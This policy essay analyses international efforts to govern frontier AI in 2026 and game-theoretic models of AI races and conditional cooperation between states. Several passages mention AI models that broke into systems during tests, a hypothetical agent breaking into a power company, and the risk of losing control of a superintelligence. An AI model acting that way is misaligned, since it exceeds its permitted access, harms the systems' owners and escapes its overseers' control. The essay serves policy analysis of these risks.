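China presents itself as the defender of open access and of each country's right to choose. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the council against forming cliques and forcing other countries to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He urged countries to promote open-source models, as China does. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control. Promoting open models partly conflicts with that goal, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Fu would presumably answer that the alternative leaves most of the world dependent on a few American companies, an argument that has some merit after the June shutdown of Anthropic's models.

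European governments are the most willing to write common rules. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said the international community must regulate AI to get the most from it and avoid the worst. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said companies were right to tell governments that the industry could not be left to prevent disaster on its own. But Europeans also want to stay free to regulate, even against an ally's wishes, as their doubts about the American supply-chain accord showed.

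Developing countries tend to ask for both protection and access. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, told the council that "the cost of today's hesitation" must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe", and Mottley argued at Bridgetown that a country needs its own capacity to protect its people. But they do not act as a bloc. Kenya and South Africa endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, while India did not endorse it and joined the American supply-chain accord.

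### The Call for Control

The Call appeared two days before the Security Council met. It makes a different request of each of three groups, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
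- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The request to companies involves mandatory testing, but a test is mandatory only if someone can require it. In practice, the signatories would have to pass laws, and the Call contains no request for such laws. The most ambitious proposal is an institution that would convene states at capability thresholds, though UN members need only "explore" it. The institution would also need thresholds, which the AI summits have so far failed to produce.

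On 21 September the list had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Other leaders could still sign.

Countries that did not sign are not necessarily opposed. France convened the Security Council meeting that same week. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and both countries joined Japan in signing the Paris Call in November. The absence of the United States and China matters more, because although the signatories could run a shared incident system, it would not cover most of the companies whose accidents prompted the Call. Those companies would have to volunteer, or be required to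 report by the laws of countries where they do business.

### The G7, the Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica

The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the EU taking part. It includes the largest producer of frontier models, the United States, but not the second largest, China. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, later created a common format in which companies can voluntarily report how they apply the code.

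G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, in June 2026. A group of seven can talk more frankly than the UN, and its members already share many laws and habits. But the G7 works by consensus, so a demanding rule on frontier AI still needs American support. Later that month the US State Department published a declaration in which nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration shows that countries can also form a coalition around having fewer rules.

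China has built its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The agreement invokes the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, after the ceremony.

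The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". China's foreign ministry has said that the plan reflects the hopes of the Global South and would help to close the gap in access to AI. The aims include no power to inspect data centres, set binding limits or penalise members. It is too early to call the organisation either a global regulator or an empty gesture. If it gets staff and money, it could become the place where many developing countries obtain training, models and technical standards, which would give China considerable influence without formal powers.

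The American counterpart is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF also counts 35 signatories to a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which appears to be the pro-growth declaration.

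A smaller group went further in November with the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Ten governments signed it: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Some headlines mention nine countries. The signatories agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

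According to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the declaration covers both "sensitive technology", which includes software, materials, know-how and the means of production, and "critical infrastructure", which includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, explained this breadth by saying that a chip's design, the machines that make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. The State Department proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, industrial uses of AI, supply-chain cooperation, a supply-chain security centre, and technology security.

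There is still no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limit on exports to China. The accord is broad in scope, but a government could sign it without changing its export rules. It also does nothing to make frontier models safer, though it could help with safety rules later, because governments that can track chips together would be better placed to verify compliance with a limit on computing power.

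Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign within days, according to the same report, although some EU members worried that the American terms were too broad and might restrict Europe's technology policy. China's foreign ministry replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive circles. China had itself founded an organisation with 29 signatories four months earlier, though it would say that this one differs because other countries can join.

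Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control, so the memberships overlap more than talk of rival camps suggests. These states can secure chips with the United States and still ask for an international institution that it opposes. Such states could carry ideas between the groups, though they may also have signed both texts because neither requires much of them.

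### US–China talks

Talks between the United States and China have only two governments to satisfy, and those two countries control most of the world's frontier computing power. The talks could in principle produce a deeper agreement than any other forum. So far they have produced a promise to communicate and a spoken understanding about military AI.

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September, the two governments held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called their first AI dialogue. It was the first under this American administration, but Biden administration officials had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024. Xi visited Washington the same week as the September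 dialogue and urged safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Even so, the visit produced the most concrete result of the year. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts cited in the article saw no major breakthrough, but thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. For example, if an AI agent in one country broke into a power company in the other, the victim's government might mistake an accident for an attack if it had no trusted channel.

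The channel's usefulness will depend on details the announcement left open. Officials have to agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. Each government also has to learn of incidents from its own companies. A hotline between capitals would not have helped with Google's break-ins if Google had not told Washington.

According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. However, Trump said in November that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a specific definition. The official Chinese account of that meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

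Reports of that meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a financial news aggregator, reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not contain the phrase. It reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, but says both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

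Bessent gave the American account in a television interview the next day. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and he mentioned other safeguards without specifying them. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose name for this understanding. Together, the official accounts support the claim that the leaders share a view about human control, and that an American minister regards part of it as an agreement, but not that the two countries adopted a set of safety rules.

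Bessent's own wording is ambiguous. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A commander who orders an attack and sends drones that choose their own targets would satisfy the last version but perhaps not the first. "Involved" could also mean either approving each strike or just watching a screen. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out nine days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

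The Shenzhen understanding has a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would reach much further, to ordinary military operations, but its terms are less clear. In both cases each side was probably promising something it already wanted to do, since few leaders are eager to let machines run a war. These commitments will come under pressure later if one side's autonomous weapons react faster than any human can.

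The two governments were competing hard that week. The State Department published the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions on the 16th, three days before the leaders met. Bessent argued that competition had nothing to do with the military understanding. That is plausible for a rule both sides find convenient, but less so for a limit on training or computing power, which would directly affect the competition. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) expected the two sides to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. If they later wanted a binding treaty, Trump or a successor would also have to deal with a Congress that changed hands in the November elections.

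### The G20 and Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The G20 may be the most practical forum for a rule on frontier AI. It includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil and other large developing countries, yet is small enough for leaders to negotiate in one room. It also decides by consensus, and the United States chairs it in 2026.

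The United States has used its position as G20 chair to keep AI regulation off the agenda. Before ministers met in North Carolina in September, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The ministers then agreed on a statement and a set of "Carolina Principles" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*). The principles call on countries to invest in basic research, help new technologies reach the market, and support the adoption of trusted technology. The statement covers pro-innovation policy, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains.

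The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the consensus "no small feat", and it was a diplomatic success given how badly some of the members get on. But the ministers agreed on promoting innovation, where their interests already overlap, and the principles do not require developers to test models or report accidents.

There is little sign that the G20 summit in Miami will add much. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reports that unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post in July that the United States had hollowed out the G20 agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for a meeting with Xi. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "supporting super intelligence" as a theme under innovation. Trump and Xi mostly have trade to discuss, including tariff cuts and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. They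 could also use the meeting to say who will run the incident channel and what it will cover, which would be more useful than another statement of principle.

Britain takes over the G20 in 2027, and Miliband has promised to put the control of AI at the centre of its agenda and seek a single set of global standards. He will need American and Chinese consent, and neither country is likely to agree to a new regulator soon. Common technical standards look more achievable, because the American objection is to new governing structures and the ministers' statement already has a section on "standards for AI". A shared format for reporting incidents would fit in that section and build on the one request common to the speakers at the Security Council, the signatories of the Call for Control and the US–China channel.

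## The argument that states adopt rules only if they expect others to comply

A shared format for incident reports would ask little of any G20 member. Governments have been slower to accept rules that would hold back their own developers, and a common explanation is that each is waiting for the others. Conditional adoption means taking on a rule only if enough other states seem likely to take it on and keep it. The argument that governments behave this way has five steps:

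1. Restraint is costly for the state that practises it.
2. Much of the benefit depends on whether other states restrain themselves too.
3. A state that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals.
4. Governments weigh these costs and benefits before they adopt a rule.
5. They therefore adopt a costly rule only when they expect enough other states to comply.

### Objections to each step

Restraint isn't always expensive. Testing a model before release probably costs much less than training it, and a developer may win customers by passing a respected test. The first premise is therefore weak for shallow rules and stronger for deeper ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a very deep rule, under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of superintelligence,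 meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Even they concede that the halt would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections.

The second premise is open to objection for harms that arise where people use a system, because a country that makes its hospitals test AI tools protects its own patients whatever happens abroad. A country's own rules protect it much less from a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download, or from one that escapes its developer's control. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A unilateral pause would therefore burden Americans and only delay the danger.

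As for the third premise, falling behind matters less if winning is worth less than governments think, and a country that is well ahead can slow down and still lead. But Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, which leaves little room for a long pause. A government may also race while knowing that racing is dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back. If the government considers both outcomes equally bad and cares above all about survival, it will build, because building carries the smaller risk.

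The political scientist Robert Jervis described a more general form of this problem, the security dilemma, in 1978. A state arms to protect itself and thereby frightens its rivals into arming too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that this happens especially when states cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. An AI model that finds flaws in software is hard to classify as either, because defenders can use it to patch the flaws and attackers to exploit them.

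The fourth premise treats a government as a single decision-maker, although its choices reflect ministers' desire to win the next election, lobbying by companies and disagreements between agencies. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states as rational players in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but admit that America's four-year election cycle can favour short-term decisions that harm the country in the long run. However, the premise requires only that the prospect of losing out to a rival carries some weight, not that governments calculate precisely. Domestic politics often adds to that weight, since an opposition party can attack a government for constraining its own country. Theory cannot settle how much this prospect matters in practice, so the question needs evidence about how governments behave.

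A government that adopts a rule first to show that it is workable, and so encourage others to adopt it, is still acting on an expectation that they will follow. An exception would be a government that adopts a burdensome rule while expecting nobody to copy it. It would need some other reason to do so, such as a benefit at home.

### A two-state example

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to comply with a limit on frontier AI, and neither knows what the other will do. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second. Higher numbers are better.

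| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B complies.

- If A complies, it can expect 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*.
- If A defects, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Complying is better for A when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3. At *p* = 0.5, A expects 2 from complying and 2.5 from defecting, so it defects, even though it prefers mutual compliance to any other outcome. At *p* = 0.8, it expects 3.2 from complying and 2.8 from defecting, so it complies.

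Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to. Some writers call it a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, mutual compliance and mutual defection, in which neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Two governments can therefore get stuck defecting even though both would prefer that both comply.

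The threshold of 2/3 depends on how much a state loses by misjudging its rival. If it trusts its rival and complies but the rival defects, it gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. If it distrusts its rival and defects but the rival complies, it gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. The threshold is the loss from misplaced trust divided by the sum of both losses, 2/(2 + 1).

Katzke and Futerman use more extreme payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that shows restraint alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two payoffs, but their argument works only with the order given here.) A state therefore loses 1 if it wrongly trusts the other and 8 if it wrongly suspects it, so the threshold for confidence in the other's restraint falls to 1/9, or about 11 per cent. They conclude that the checks on a superintelligence agreement could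 be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. That follows from the payoffs, but the gap between 10 and 1 already assumes that a race would be close to ruinous for everyone.

### When expectations are not enough

If the payoff for defecting against a complier rises from 3 to 5 and everything else stays the same, A can expect 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p* from defecting. Complying is better only if 4*p* > 2 + 3*p*, which would require *p* to be greater than 2. This is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if A is certain that B will comply, it gets 5 by defecting and only 4 by complying.

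The new payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Both states would still prefer 4 each to 2 each, but greater trust alone cannot get them there. The argument for conditional adoption says that states adopt a costly rule only if they expect others to comply, which does not mean that they will adopt it whenever they expect compliance.

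To escape a prisoner's dilemma, states have to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing defectors. Damage to a state's reputation can act as a mild penalty. Finke considers an agreement whose members could not shut down each other's AI projects, and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Changing what states want can also work. According to *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, the dilemma would become a coordination problem if each nation came to prefer doing its part whenever most others committed to do theirs.

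Repeated dealings can help too. If A and B face the same choice every year, each can threaten to defect for good once the other defects. Defecting then earns 5 this year and 2 in every later year, while complying earns 4 every year. If there is more than a one-in-three chance each year that the game will continue, a state that expects its rival to follow this strategy does better by complying.

But this threat may lose its force in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Abraham and colleagues define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. In their repeated model, AGI arrives only once and ends the game, so a state that gets there first can't be punished in a later round. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns from AI then matter more than the final prize. Two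 governments would therefore find restraint easiest to sustain while AGI still looked remote, which is also when they would see the least need for it.

### Which game describes AI

Both the pessimists and the optimists draw on Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a founding work on bargaining between rivals. Abraham and colleagues cite it on how countries get locked into bad outcomes that none can escape alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite it on how rivals can restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding disaster.

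In the one-shot version of the RAND model, the type of game depends on two quantities. Two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The winner's payoff exceeds the loser's by *v*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, representing the shared risk of disaster.

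A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its expected payoff by *g* = (0.5 − *x*)*v*, before subtracting the shared cost *c*. If *g* is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is less than *c*, they are in an assurance game, and caution has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the rival is cautious exceeds *g*/*c*. Suppose *v* is 8 and *x* is 0.25, so that *g* is 2. If *c* is 1, no amount of trust makes caution the better choice. If *c* is 3, the threshold is 2/3, as in the two-state example. If *c* is 20, it is 1/10.

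*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the gain from winning with the loss from disaster to work out how likely disaster must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If a rival pauses, building superintelligence offers a chance of victory and a risk of killing everyone, while pausing too keeps things as they are. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, pausing is better only when the risk exceeds 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

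The essay points out that this tipping point does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But the more a state fears losing, the more confident it needs to be that its rival will pause. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1 and disaster −9. If losing is worth −1, the essay's assumptions imply that a state should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is worth −5, the figure rises to 71 per cent. So a government that dreads a rival's victory can have good reason to race even in an assurance game.

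Other writers also find payoffs that favour cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, assigns a payoff of 5 to each side for mutual restraint, 3 to a side that races alone and 0 to the side left behind. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by Root, finds that adding shared existential risks to a model of the AGI race could create conditions for cooperation.

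This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each result depends on how the modeller weighs disaster against victory. The results show what follows from a belief about AI risk, not whether the belief is correct. Both governments also have to hold the belief. If Washington thinks the gains from winning outweigh the risks and Beijing thinks the opposite, Washington will race whatever it expects Beijing to do. Beijing, if it knows this, will race too. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate that are based on a shared understanding of the risks.

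### Adding more states

With more than two states, a government has to estimate the chance that all the essential ones comply. Suppose it thinks each of the others is 90 per cent likely to do so, independently of the rest. The chance that they all comply is 0.9³, or 0.73, with three others and 0.9⁵, or 0.59, with five. If the threshold is 2/3, the government should join three others but not five, although it trusts each state just as much in both cases. To pass the threshold with five others, each would have to be about 92 per cent likely to comply, and with twenty, about 98 per cent.

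Governments watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. If the five others would either all comply or all defect, the chance of full compliance would stay at 90 per cent. States also need less trust in each other if a rule can survive one defector. If compliance by four of the five is enough, the chance of success is 92 per cent, even with independent decisions. The number of states that must comply can therefore matter more than the number that sign.

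Race models give further reasons to worry about the number of competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger of a disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

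*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, which seems to count against openness. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

The models differ in how often players can act on the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners and no later chance to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms adjust their speed continuously, so each can slow down for as long as it sees the other doing the same. For governments, this suggests that a report on how far ahead a rival is could speed up a race, while regular evidence that the rival is keeping to a limit could help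 prevent one.

### Barrett and the temptation to stay out

In an assurance game, expecting more compliance always makes a state more willing to join, but with other payoffs it can make the state less willing. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asks when an agreement can be self-enforcing. No world government can make states join or obey, so the agreement lasts only if no country gains by staying out and no member gains by breaking it.

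A simple numerical version of Barrett's model shows the difficulty. Suppose ten states can each adopt a safety measure. Each measure gives every state a benefit of 1, but the state that adopts it loses 2.5. No state would act alone, because it would lose 2.5 to gain 1. If all ten act, each has a net gain of 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

- An agreement between three states can last. Each member gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing.
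- An agreement between four states cannot. Each member gains 1.5. But if one leaves, the other three still gain 0.5 each, so they continue, and the state that left gets 3 for free.

The fourth state stays out because it expects the others to comply. Only a threat by the other three to abandon the agreement could keep it in, and that threat is not credible because they would hurt themselves by carrying it out. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies similar theory to disease control, describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick, in which members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves.

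The same arithmetic explains why Barrett finds that the international system can sustain full cooperation among 200 or so countries only when the total gains are small. For 200 states to sustain full cooperation in this example, each measure would have to cost between 199 and 200, so that a single departure would make it not worthwhile for the others to continue. But then each state would gain less than 1 from an agreement that covered the world.

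Barrett then supposes that every state always keeps the agreements it signs. For an important class of problems, this does not change how much states can achieve, because cooperation is limited by the temptation to stay out of an agreement rather than to cheat on it. A government considering a burdensome rule therefore has to ask who will sign, whether they will comply, and whether the others would carry on without it.

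The economists Karp and Simon (2012) argue that the pessimism about large groups rests on particular mathematical examples. They identify conditions in which many states can sustain an agreement even when the potential gains are large. Small groups have better prospects. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that cooperation among a few countries should be able to raise total benefits significantly, though it is not guaranteed to.

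Frontier AI also differs from Barrett's model, which assumes that all countries are alike. If either the United States or China stayed out of a limit on frontier AI, it could not reasonably expect the other to keep to it for long. They are like members of the three-state agreement, which collapses if anyone leaves. A middle-sized country is more like the fourth state, since it could hope to enjoy a safer world while its own developers continued without the limit. Free-riding is therefore a bigger problem for extending a US–China agreement to other countries than for reaching one.

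### Who has to comply

In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett sorts global benefits by whose effort produces them, and the categories suit AI well. Some benefits can come from a single effort. If one laboratory publishes a better way to keep models under control, everyone can use it. Other benefits depend on the combined effort of all states. A database of AI incidents becomes more useful with every country that contributes, but it still works if some do not. Still others depend on the states that do least. If ten governments ban the release of a dangerous model's weights and an eleventh lets a company publish them, the ban fails everywhere.

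Only that last case needs near-global compliance, and even then only among states where somebody could build or release such a model. The number of these states depends on how long the rule must last. Scher and colleagues think a US–China agreement without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. A short pause might therefore need just two governments. The two would need to bring in or restrain every country with a potential developer for a pause to last decades, as Scher and colleagues intend. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, though their draft also provides for sanctions.

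Finke assumes an intermediate case, in which the NATO countries and China sign but some weaker states do not. Such an agreement could work while the outsiders remained far behind, but its members would have to keep checking that they were still behind. The number of capable states might be small at first and much larger ten years later, as chips spread and training becomes more efficient. Members would then need to trust more governments, and the calculation with five or twenty others would become relevant.

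### Rules that need less trust

The argument for conditional adoption does not apply to every rule. Roussel and colleagues illustrate an easier problem with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Each needs to know where the other is going, but neither has a reason to lie about it, because they would then end up apart. Technical formats often work like this. A country that uses its own format for test results mostly makes those results harder to compare with other countries' results. Governments may still argue over which format to use, but once they have chosen one, none of them gains by secretly using another.

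Researchers commonly separate these situations. Barrett's book has one chapter on mutual restraint and another on coordination and global standards. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in strategic dilemmas, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, adopting safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination problem.

A single agreement can contain more than one of these problems. States can easily agree on a common form for incident reports, but getting it filled in honestly is harder because a report can embarrass the government or company that files it and help its competitors. States could therefore agree on a form long before they trust each other to fill it in honestly.

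Trust also matters less for safety rules that mainly protect a country's own citizens. If a rule for AI tools in banks is worth 3 to the country that adopts it and costs 1, the country gains 2 at any value of *p*. Companies may threaten to move somewhere with looser rules, but the rule can still apply to them there, as the EU's AI Act does. A government that waits for others before adopting such a rule is probably giving up a benefit and gaining nothing in return.

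### When restraint pays alone

Some writers go further and argue that a state can benefit from restraint even on frontier AI, because unsafe AI also harms the state that builds it. Katzke and Futerman list three dangers for a state that races to superintelligence. Its rivals may attack before it succeeds, it may lose control of the system, or the few people who control the system may gain enough power to overturn the state's political institutions, a danger even for a state with no rivals.

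This is a strong argument against wanting a race, but a state could accept it and still race if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman themselves treat the situation as a trust dilemma. Restraint is the better choice regardless of what a rival does only if it leaves a state better off even while the rival races.

Roussel and colleagues calculate when that would happen. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses develops more slowly but without risk, and it can still win. The result depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. The table uses their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the outcome. In this race, the leading state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.

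| Position | Cost at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 times the value of winning | 8.9 times |
| Ahead | Any cost | 1.4 times |
| Behind | 3.6 times | 16.4 times |

If two evenly matched states consider catastrophe between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, they are in an assurance game, where each should pause only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. A leading state would pause at a much lower ratio because it can slow down and still expect to win. At a ratio of 2, it would pause alone while the state behind it raced to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion.

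These results are sensitive to the 15 per cent assumption, and real pauses are not free of risk. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the model shows that the same belief about risk can justify restraint for one country and racing for another.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result with a different model, in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety. When the risk is low, slowing down to match safety research is not a stable outcome, and the firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and slowing down are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, slowing down together is stable, but racing at every opportunity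 is not.

Slowing down together becomes stable at the lower boundary, where the risk outweighs the profit growth that both firms give up by doing so. Racing stops being stable at the higher boundary, where the risk outweighs the growth that one firm gives up by slowing alone. A firm gives up more by slowing alone because its rival keeps advancing. In one example between the boundaries, a leader that slows down until its racing rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. This small difference is enough to make the leader race.

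Above the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races. Only the leader can gain this way, because the risk depends on the most advanced AI model in the world. Fudenberg and Koh built their model for companies and think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about lost profits. If they also cared about harm to society, they would have more reason to slow down.

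In the RAND model, a country never benefits from holding back alone. If either country accelerates, both face the full shared risk, so a country that holds back alone reduces its chance of winning without reducing its risk. Similarly, in the LessWrong essay's basic model, a state has no reason to pause alone unless disaster is certain. But the essay adds that this changes if the losing side's AI can also cause a disaster.

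Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much danger a second reckless developer adds. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would decide everyone's fate, a state that expects its rival to build one gains little by holding back. But every state has some reason to be careful, whatever the others do, if each careless project brings its own chance of an accident. The break-ins during AI tests in 2026 were separate accidents of this kind, since each developer could have prevented its own by containing its models.

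## Evidence on whether governments and citizens wait for others

The best evidence on whether governments wait for others would come from rules that are burdensome for a government and whose benefits depend on what other states do. If a government adopts such a rule alone and expects no others to follow, that is evidence against the claim that governments wait. Adopting a rule that imposes little burden or brings benefits at home is weak evidence either way.

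### Governments that moved first

China had binding rules on generative AI a year before the EU's AI Act came into force. It regulated recommendation algorithms from March 2022, synthetic images, audio and video from January 2023, and generative AI services from August 2023. A company whose public chatbot could sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The chatbot's output must also reflect "core socialist values".

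The Chinese government regulated AI without waiting for the United States, but it had little reason to wait. Regulation gives it control over what people in China read whether or not the United States regulates anything. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do little to hold back frontier research.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when neither the United States nor China had a comparable general law. No clause suspends the Act if other countries don't adopt similar rules. Most of it concerns harms that arise in the place where people use an AI system, such as unfair hiring or lending, so Europeans benefit even if no other country copies the Act.

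The Act's rules for general-purpose models are a better test, because they deal with risks that cross borders. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The EU adopted these rules without waiting for other governments. But it had few frontier developers of its own to hold back, so most of the burden of complying fell on American companies. European officials also hoped that other governments would copy the Act, as many had copied the EU's data protection law.

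### The European postponement

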